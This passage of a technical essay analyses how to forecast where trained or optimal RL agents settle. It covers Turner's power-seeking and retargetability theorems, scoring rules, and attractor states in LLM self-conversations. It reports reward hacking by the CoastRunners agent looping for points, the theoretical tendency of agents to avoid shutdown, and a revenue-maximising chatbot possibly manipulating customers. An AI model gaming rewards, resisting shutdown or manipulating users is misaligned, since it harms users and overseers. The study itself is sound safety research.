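Huang measured convergence in three simulated robot tasks with restarting episodes. The distribution of states settled after about two average episode lengths in Hopper and about 24 in Humanoid. In HalfCheetah it never stopped fluctuating around the long-run distribution. Huang proves that a restarting process with finite average episode length always has a unique long-run distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that the probabilities converge to it. They do converge if two possible episode lengths have no common factor. If all episodes have the same length, copies of the process that start together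 also restart together and never drift apart.

That paper's remedy is to add a pause of random length before each episode. With the pause, all three tasks came close to their long-run distributions within three times the average episode length. The pause doesn't change the relative shares of time spent in the other states, so the observer can discard the paused steps. An observer who only wants shares of time can instead skip the pause and average over complete episodes.

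### Choosing the summary

The observer first uses the agent's criterion to find its policy, or a probability for each policy if the reward is unknown. The choice of summary then depends on who will use the forecast and over what period:

- If the process returns to its start with a constant probability at each step, report discounted visits calculated with that probability. For other kinds of restart, divide expected visits per episode by expected episode length.
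- If the user will see N steps, and N is not much longer than the approach and the mixing time together, report expected frequencies over those N steps.
- If the user has to act at a particular step, report the cycle with its phase, or the probability of each state at that step.
- In other cases, report a probability for each ending, the shares of time within it, and the likely time until the agent reaches it.

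The last option is the best default for a single agent with an unknown reward. The observer can calculate expected shares from it, but can't recover the endings from expected shares. For example, expected shares of one half in L1 and one half in L2 could come from an agent that alternates between them, or from averaging two agents, one that stays in L1 and one that stays in L2.

The discounted visit distribution with the agent's own γ appears in this list only where γ matches a real restart probability. If the user also values early events more, a different discount rate may be appropriate. For example, a firm that pays for repairs might discount their cost at its own interest rate, whatever rate the agent uses.

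### Scoring the forecast

To find out whether a forecast is any good, the observer needs a rule that compares the stated probabilities with what happens. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review *proper* scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Lower scores are better in their convention. Two common rules are:

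- the Brier score, which for several endings adds up (p − y)² over all of them, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for the ending that occurs and 0 for the others
- the logarithmic score, which is −log p for the ending that occurs.

In the small environment with independent uniform rewards, four forecasts for an average-reward agent have the following expected scores.

| Forecast | Brier | Logarithmic |
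|---|---|---|
| The exact probabilities | 0.785 | 1.565 |
| ¼ each for staying in O, L1, R1 and R2 | 0.797 | infinite |
| ⅕ each for the five undominated endings | 0.800 | 1.609 |
| Certainty that the agent stays in R2 | 1.529 | infinite |

The exact probabilities have the best expected score under both rules, because both rules are proper. The two rules rank the second and third forecasts in opposite orders. An observer who assumes the agent will come to rest does slightly better on the Brier score than one who spreads the probability over all five endings, but receives an infinite logarithmic penalty the first time an agent alternates. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule should depend on how the forecast will be used. The logarithmic score suits an observer for whom declaring a possible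 ending impossible would be a serious failure.

Scores for a single number need more care. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) stresses that the choice of score also determines what kind of forecast people are encouraged to make. Suppose the observer must report the share of time the agent will spend in each state. Under squared error, the best report is the expected share, which is 0.247 for L1. Under absolute error, the best report is the median, which is zero for all eight states because each state has a share of zero in most of the possible cases, even though the true shares always add up to 1. Squared error avoids this problem but tests only the expected shares. It can't distinguish an observer who expects each agent to spend a quarter of its time in L1 from one who expects a quarter of agents to spend all their time there.

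A single agent provides very little evidence about which forecast is better. The exact forecast beats the equal forecast for five endings by 0.015 per agent on average on the Brier score, but the difference for an individual agent has a standard deviation of 0.083. The observer would need about 120 agents for the average difference to exceed twice its standard error. These agents must be independent, so 120 copies that share one reward function count as one case.

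The observer should choose the summary and the length of the record before looking at the results. In a deterministic environment with a fixed policy, the observer knows the ending as soon as the agent revisits a state. With random transitions, no finite record can prove that a state is recurrent, because the agent might still leave what looks like its ending. In that case, the observer can score a forecast of frequencies over the N recorded steps and test the long-run claim on longer records.

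## Testing the forecast on agents that are not optimal

Suppose an agent can reach 99 states with equal ease and stay in any of them, and their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The expected gap between the best and second-best of n such rewards is 1/(n+1), which is 0.01 here. With probability 0.63, at least one other state has a reward within 0.01 of the best, and on average about five have rewards within 0.05 of it. An agent that misjudges rewards by a few hundredths will therefore often settle in the wrong state.

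A forecast of a large set of states is more robust. Suppose 90 of the states lie behind one move and nine behind another. An agent that takes the second-best state instead of the best still ends on the same side as the best state with probability 0.83. If the agent's errors favour no state, it is still equally likely to end in any of the 99, so an observer who doesn't know the rewards can still give the larger side a probability of 90/99, or 0.91.

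Errors that favour the smaller side reduce the forecast's accuracy more. An agent that chooses the smaller side whenever it offers a state within 0.01 of the best will end there with probability 0.17 instead of 0.09. If the agent accepts a loss of up to 0.05, the probability rises to 0.43. The observer therefore needs to know both the direction and the size of the errors.

### Policies that are almost optimal

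Turner extends some of his theorems to nearly optimal agents in an appendix to his thesis. A policy is ε-optimal if, at every state, its value from the next step onwards, multiplied by 1−γ as before, is within ε of the best possible.

One of the theorems concerns POWER, Turner's measure of how useful a state is to agents with different goals. It is the best value an agent can obtain after leaving the state, averaged over reward functions. In the small environment with uniform rewards, as γ approaches 1, POWER tends to 2/3 at R0, 7/12 at L0 and 1/2 at O. An ε-optimal agent loses at most ε for each reward function, and so at most ε on average. R0 leads L0 by 1/12, so R0 stays ahead for any ε below about 0.083.

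Optimality probabilities are harder to extend, because several endings can be ε-optimal for the same reward function. The observer can only work out a range for how often the agent ends in O. The agent ends there most often if it goes to O whenever O is within ε of optimal, and least often if it goes to O only when every other ending is more than ε below optimal. For average reward and independent uniform rewards, the probabilities are as follows.

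| Tolerated loss ε | Lowest probability of ending in O | Highest probability of ending in O |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| 0.01 | 0.226 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.335 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Accepting a loss of ε to reach O has the same effect as adding ε to O's reward. The highest probability for ε = 0.5 is therefore 0.726, the same as with the earlier bonus of ½. If all rewards lie between b and c, every policy is ε-optimal once ε reaches c − b. The last row illustrates this result, which Turner describes as "anything goes".

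Turner also proves that if one set of behaviours is more than k times as likely to be optimal as another, it is still more than k times as likely to be ε-optimal when ε is small enough. In the small environment, avoiding O keeps its three-to-one advantage up to an ε of about 0.028. But the result compares how many reward functions make each behaviour ε-optimal, and the same reward function can allow both. At ε = 0.5, 99% of reward functions allow the agent to avoid O and 73% allow it to end there. Turner notes that the agent could seek power less often than the theorem suggests, depending on how it chooses among the ε-optimal policies.

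He proves the result on optimality probabilities for discounting agents and leaves the version for recurrent state distributions as a conjecture. He also doubts that any of these results matter much in practice, because the required ε may be extremely small. The table supports his doubt for exact probabilities, which are already uncertain by almost 0.2 at ε = 0.1. Rough comparisons still hold at larger values of ε than exact probabilities do. At ε = 0.1, the agent is still more likely than not to avoid O, whether its errors lead toward O or away from it.

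### Rare mistakes with permanent effects

A policy can be close to optimal in value and still lead to a completely different ending. Suppose R1 has a reward of 1 and O has a reward of 0, and R1 also has an exit to O. An optimal agent would stay in R1 forever. A trained agent takes the exit by mistake once in 10,000 steps on average, so it is certain to end in O. With γ = 0.99, its value at R1 is

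0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9999) = 0.990,

compared with 1 for the optimal agent. The policy is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01, but the forecast that it ends in R1 is wrong with probability 1. Discounting hides the mistake because it usually happens after the rewards have lost nearly all their weight.

The same kind of mistake is almost harmless if the agent can undo it, for example by returning to R1 after slipping into R2. An observer of a trained agent should therefore check whether an ordinary error could make it leave the predicted ending permanently. If so, the agent's error rate determines how long it stays there. In the example, half of the agents have left R1 after about 6,900 steps.

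### What counts as a state

The arguments about recurrence require a state to contain everything that affects what happens next. Including the agent's full history in the state meets this requirement, but the history grows at every step, so no state occurs twice. Every state is then transient and has a long-run share of time of zero, so there is no recurrent state distribution to forecast.

Adding the history also changes the number of endings. Suppose the agent in the small environment makes ten moves from Start, and its reward depends only on the final record. The observer treats the rewards of all possible records as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The forecast is different for each of three kinds of record.

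| What the record contains | Left | O | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final location | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Every location visited | 0.148 | 0.002 | 0.850 |
| Every button pressed, including presses with no effect | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the first row, the agent can finish in any of five locations: two on the left, two on the right, and O. In the second, there are 512 possible histories on the right and 89 on the left, but only one in O. For the third row, suppose the agent has three buttons in every state, and a logger records each press even after the agent reaches O. Each first press then leads to 3⁹ = 19,683 possible records, so counting records gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid O.

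The action log is an objection to any claim that most goals lead agents to avoid shutdown. Adding a log doesn't change what the agent can do to the rest of the world, but it removes the tendency that the theorems predict. One reply is that the log also makes many more reward functions possible, including ones that reward any sequence of button presses, whatever its effects. Most people care about what the agent brings about, so they would give the same reward to all records that end in the same location. With that restriction, the forecast is again the one in the first row.

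A second reply is that the logger differs from an ordinary recording device because it keeps recording the agent's choices whatever happens to the agent. A security camera stops recording differences in the agent's behaviour once the agent is destroyed, so destruction still cuts off many possible futures. This reply works for cameras, but the objection can be restated without a logger, because in a deterministic world with reversible physics, a sufficiently detailed description of the present determines the past.

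The same problem arises for a sales chatbot if the state is all the text in the conversation. If the chatbot can always add another message, even after the customer has left, each sequence of messages leads to its own state and every branch contains the same number of continuations. Under independent rewards, the chatbot then has no tendency to produce one kind of message over another. But if its reward is the money the customer pays, the best policy may involve manipulating the customer. The count of branches doesn't rule this out, because it describes typical rewards in the model and this reward is not typical. To forecast the chatbot's behaviour, the observer would need a prior that gives more weight to simple rewards of the kind businesses use.

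A description can also be too coarse. Suppose an agent cycles through three rooms, two red and one blue, and an observer records only the colours: red, red, blue, repeating. A red room is followed by another red room half the time, but the next colour depends on which red room the agent is in, so the colours alone do not form a Markov chain. If the observer treats them as one, the model gives the correct long-run shares of 2/3 red and 1/3 blue, but it also gives a one-in-four chance that two more red rooms follow a red one, which never happens.

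Missing information can also make a temporary stop look permanent. A robot might wait in a doorway for 500 steps and leave when its battery runs low. If the observer records only its position, the robot appears to have settled there. If the state also includes the battery level, the robot is in a different state at each step.

### Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal post about the theorems. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He judged it irrelevant because it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

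In the theorems, the agent picks the policy that earns the most reward, whereas in training, the reward changes the agent's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Turner and Tadepalli make this distinction in a footnote and add that training doesn't ensure that the agent will try to maximise reward in situations unlike those it was trained in.

In the small environment, a trained agent can settle in a different state from an optimal one. Suppose O has a reward of 0.5, R2 has 0.6, and all other states have 0. An optimal average-reward agent goes to R2. A learner that tries O first gets a reward, so it becomes more likely to choose O again. If it stops exploring early, it may never discover R2. If the designers lowered O's reward to zero after training, the agent would still go there unless they trained it further. Where it settles depends on the rewards it received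 during training and the order in which it received them.

Optimal behaviour is still worth studying. Some algorithms that store a separate value for every state provably converge to an optimal policy under suitable conditions. If an agent's behaviour would be dangerous at the optimum, designers who expect training to stop short of it need to explain why. Knowing that an agent behaves optimally also helps an observer rule out some outcomes. We can be confident that a beginner won't checkmate a chess champion in two moves, even though we may not know how the champion will open the game.

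These arguments are weaker for large neural networks. The convergence proofs do not cover most of the methods used to train them, and an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. It would also take advantage of every opportunity, including ones no realistic agent could find. We can often predict a trained system's behaviour without knowing the optimal policy, for example by watching it act.

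The reply about ruling things out is the most useful one for forecasts of endings, but it doesn't always apply. An agent is unlikely to stay in a poor ending if a much better one is close by and it met both often in training. If the better ending lies at the end of a long path that the agent has never completed, knowing that it exists is little help in predicting where the agent will settle. Turner's note is therefore a strong objection to using the exact probabilities for trained agents without further evidence, but it doesn't affect their use for optimal policies.

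### Retargetability

In his note, Turner refers readers to his later work with Tadepalli, which drops the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each set of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if there is a rearrangement of the parameter that makes B more likely than A whenever the original parameter makes A more likely than B.

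Suppose n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same parameter twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The proof uses the same counting argument as for optimal agents. The earlier theorem about copies of endings is the special case in which the procedure picks an optimal policy.

Some very poor decision-makers meet the condition. An agent that picks one of the five undominated endings at random avoids O four times in five, whatever the rewards are. An agent that minimises average reward also meets it. With independent uniform rewards, this agent ends in O with probability 113/480, the same as an agent that maximises average reward. This is because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one problem into the other without changing the prior. A forecast based only on counting is therefore the same for the best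 possible agent and the worst.

Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure that fails the condition because it always makes the same choice, whatever its parameter. A learning agent can fail it for similar reasons. Turner notes that if an agent never finds the way out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, rewards elsewhere cannot affect what it learns. Changing those rewards can't make the agent leave, even if an optimal agent would leave for almost any setting of those rewards.

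Retargetability lets an observer replace the assumption that the agent is optimal with a testable claim about training. The observer can swap the rewards of two endings, retrain the agent and see whether its ending changes too. The reward need not be the agent's goal, as long as changing the reward changes the trained behaviour in the right way.

The theorem compares sets of outcomes, so it can't identify the state in which a particular agent will settle. It bears on whether the agent stays still or cycles only if the observer has defined the outcomes in those terms and checked the theorem's condition for them. It also counts parameters without regard to how likely designers are to choose them, so the earlier objections to priors over rewards still apply. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, since people want to direct them to many different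 tasks. This prediction is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The best-known example of a trained agent settling into an unexpected cycle is from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them each time. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

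An observer who knew how the points worked could have predicted that circling might earn more than finishing. If the race ends at the finish line, the agent collects nothing more, while a loop keeps producing points. But nobody recorded a forecast, and people remember the case because it was surprising. It is also unclear whether the agent found the best available loop, so the example illustrates the theory without testing it. Turner mentions a similar agent that kept a Pong ball in play indefinitely because this exploited a learned model of the reward.

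Simulations on small grids have measured POWER, but they don't test where trained agents settle. Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and the cells have independent uniform rewards. When γ is close to 0, only the next cell's reward matters. The agent has five options in the centre and three in a corner, so POWER is 5/6 in the centre and 3/4 in the corner. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 9/10 everywhere, because the agent can reach all nine cells from any of them.

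In simulated mazes, agents with γ = 0.01 have similar POWER at all junctions, while agents with γ = 0.99 have the most POWER in a few cells near the centre of the whole maze. These simulations compute optimal policies directly, so they involve no training that could go wrong. They also measure how useful a cell is as a starting point, not how often agents end there. On the three-by-three grid, the centre has the most POWER for any γ below 1, but a very patient agent is equally likely to settle in any of the nine cells.

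An experimenter could easily test the forecast directly by training 400 agents in the eight-state environment, each with its own independently drawn uniform rewards, and scoring them on average reward. If the agents are optimal, about 188 should go right, 118 left and 94 to O. The standard error on the first figure is about 10. If training has no effect on the first move, only about 133 should go right, so the two cases would be easy to distinguish. The experimenter should also compare each agent's ending with the best ending for its own rewards, because agents that minimise reward would match the totals without reaching their best endings.

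### Repetition in language models

Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and they often repeat themselves when they run on their own output for a long time. This looks like the recurrent behaviour in the theorems, and some researchers describe it with terms from dynamical systems. An attractor is a pattern that a process settles into, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it.

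Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. After a few rounds, the paraphrases tended to alternate between two similar versions. Wang and colleagues scored this by comparing each text with the one from two rounds before and subtracting the average difference from 1, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. In the English test, which used 1,000 sentences, scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

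A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a period of two. Comparing all pairs of rounds gives better evidence, because texts from even rounds resemble each other more than they resemble texts from odd rounds. The alternation persisted when the experimenters picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when they rotated among four models. They found similar cycles in polishing, clarification, changes of style and translation, with scores between 0.65 and 0.87.

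This experiment comes closest to the finite setting of the theorems. Each paraphrase depends on the previous text, and the experimenters kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which made the process nearly deterministic. A deterministic process on a finite set of texts must eventually repeat, but the theory doesn't predict repetition within 15 rounds or a period of two. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the models' tendency to reinforce certain forms of text, and to how easily a paraphrase of a paraphrase can lead back to the original. Neither explanation involves maximising reward, so the result supports the general argument for repetition but not the forecasts of optimal endings.

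Other work describes similar loops. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two models with no system instructions or shared memory became repetitive. The experimenters limited each reply to 50 tokens, which often cut sentences short, and they note that longer replies might change the pattern. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) examines loops in models that reason at length before answering. Some of these loops begin when a model reaches an impasse and keeps retrying, and its attention to its own repeated text then sustains the loop. Loops of repeated numbers also occur in base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. Repetition is therefore weak evidence that a model is pursuing a reward.

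The most widely reported attractor appears in conversations between two copies of the same Claude model. Anthropic called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all of the conversations moved from consciousness and philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes the card as reporting that models also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated evaluations, where they had specific tasks or roles. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the models to behave this way.

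Later runs gave more varied results. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises an experiment with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4, at about 72%, and for Opus 4, at about 35%. The most common topic for Opus 4.6 was performativity, at about 46%, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50%. The figure for Opus 4 is compatible with the earlier finding, because a conversation can pass through a topic without that topic dominating it. But because the models differ, an observer can't assume a new version will settle where the previous one did.

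In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models from several companies debate assigned sides of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model debated either a copy of itself or a different model. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. Replies from different models began in a shared region and moved apart over the conversation. The pattern was similar when they replaced the assigned sides with neutral roles, and when they repeated some debates with three different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices.

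To measure how distinct these final regions were, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, then divided it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation. This threshold is too low, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore exceeds 1 whenever the neighbour's endpoints have any spread, and it equals 2 for two groups with the same centre and spread. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Gemini Flash's score of 4.08 is much stronger evidence of a distinct region than Nemotron's 1.50.

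Two separate experiments gave similar results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ko and Geiping used another model to rate how much each participant commented on the conversation itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Haiku averaged 0.331 in debates with itself, and the next highest figure they highlight is 0.116, for Qwen 3.5. The conversation itself was also the most common topic in Haiku's open-ended conversations, although the tasks and measurements were different.

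The partner also affects where a conversation ends. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the replies they gave in debates with themselves. On a scale from 0 (the model ends where it would with a copy of itself) to 1 (it ends where its partner would), Claude Haiku scored 0.266 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.665. Forecasts based on a model's conversations with itself would therefore be more accurate for Haiku than for GPT-4.1 nano when either talks to another model. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that the prompt and the design of the loop can also lead to qualitatively different long-run behaviour.

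These conversations do not test the theorems about optimal policies. The models receive no reward during a conversation, and nobody knows of a reward function for which their replies are optimal. The state also includes all the text in the model's context, which usually grows with each turn. The experiments measure recurring topics or styles, and a conversation can stay on one topic without repeating a state. The experiments are still evidence that long-run behaviour can be predictable without optimality. The best forecast for a new conversation comes from earlier runs with the same model, partner and loop.

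### Signs that a forecast is failing

An observer who applies a forecast to a trained agent should look for the following signs.

- The agent never returns to an earlier state. In a deterministic environment with n states and a fixed policy, a repeat must occur within n steps. If none does, the state may include a clock or a growing history, the list of states may be incomplete, or the policy may still be changing. The observer can then forecast a simpler feature, such as location or topic, but has to check separately that this feature recurs.
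- The agent returns to the same state and then does something different. In that case the policy may be random or changing, or the description of the state may omit something that matters. Recording more variables can show which explanation is right.
- The ending changes with the random seed. The observer should first keep the trained agent fixed and repeat the run. If the ending varies, chance in the environment or in the agent's actions is responsible, and the forecast should give a probability for each ending. If it varies only when the agent is trained again, training is finding different policies, which may be tied for best or may not be optimal. A few seeds are not enough to rule this out. If two endings are equally likely, three runs will all reach the same one a quarter of the time.
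- The ending does not follow the reward. If the observer swaps the rewards of two endings, retrains the agent and finds no change, the agent may not have explored enough to discover the better one. Forecasts based on optimality or retargetability then have little support.
- The agent leaves what looked like its ending. After N steps without an exit, the observer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only exit probabilities above about 3/N per step. A thousand uneventful steps are therefore compatible with an exit probability of 0.003, which would give an average stay of only 333 steps. The agent that leaves R1 by mistake once in 10,000 steps would still be there after 1,000 steps in nine runs out of ten. Longer runs help, and so does starting some runs close to a suspected exit.
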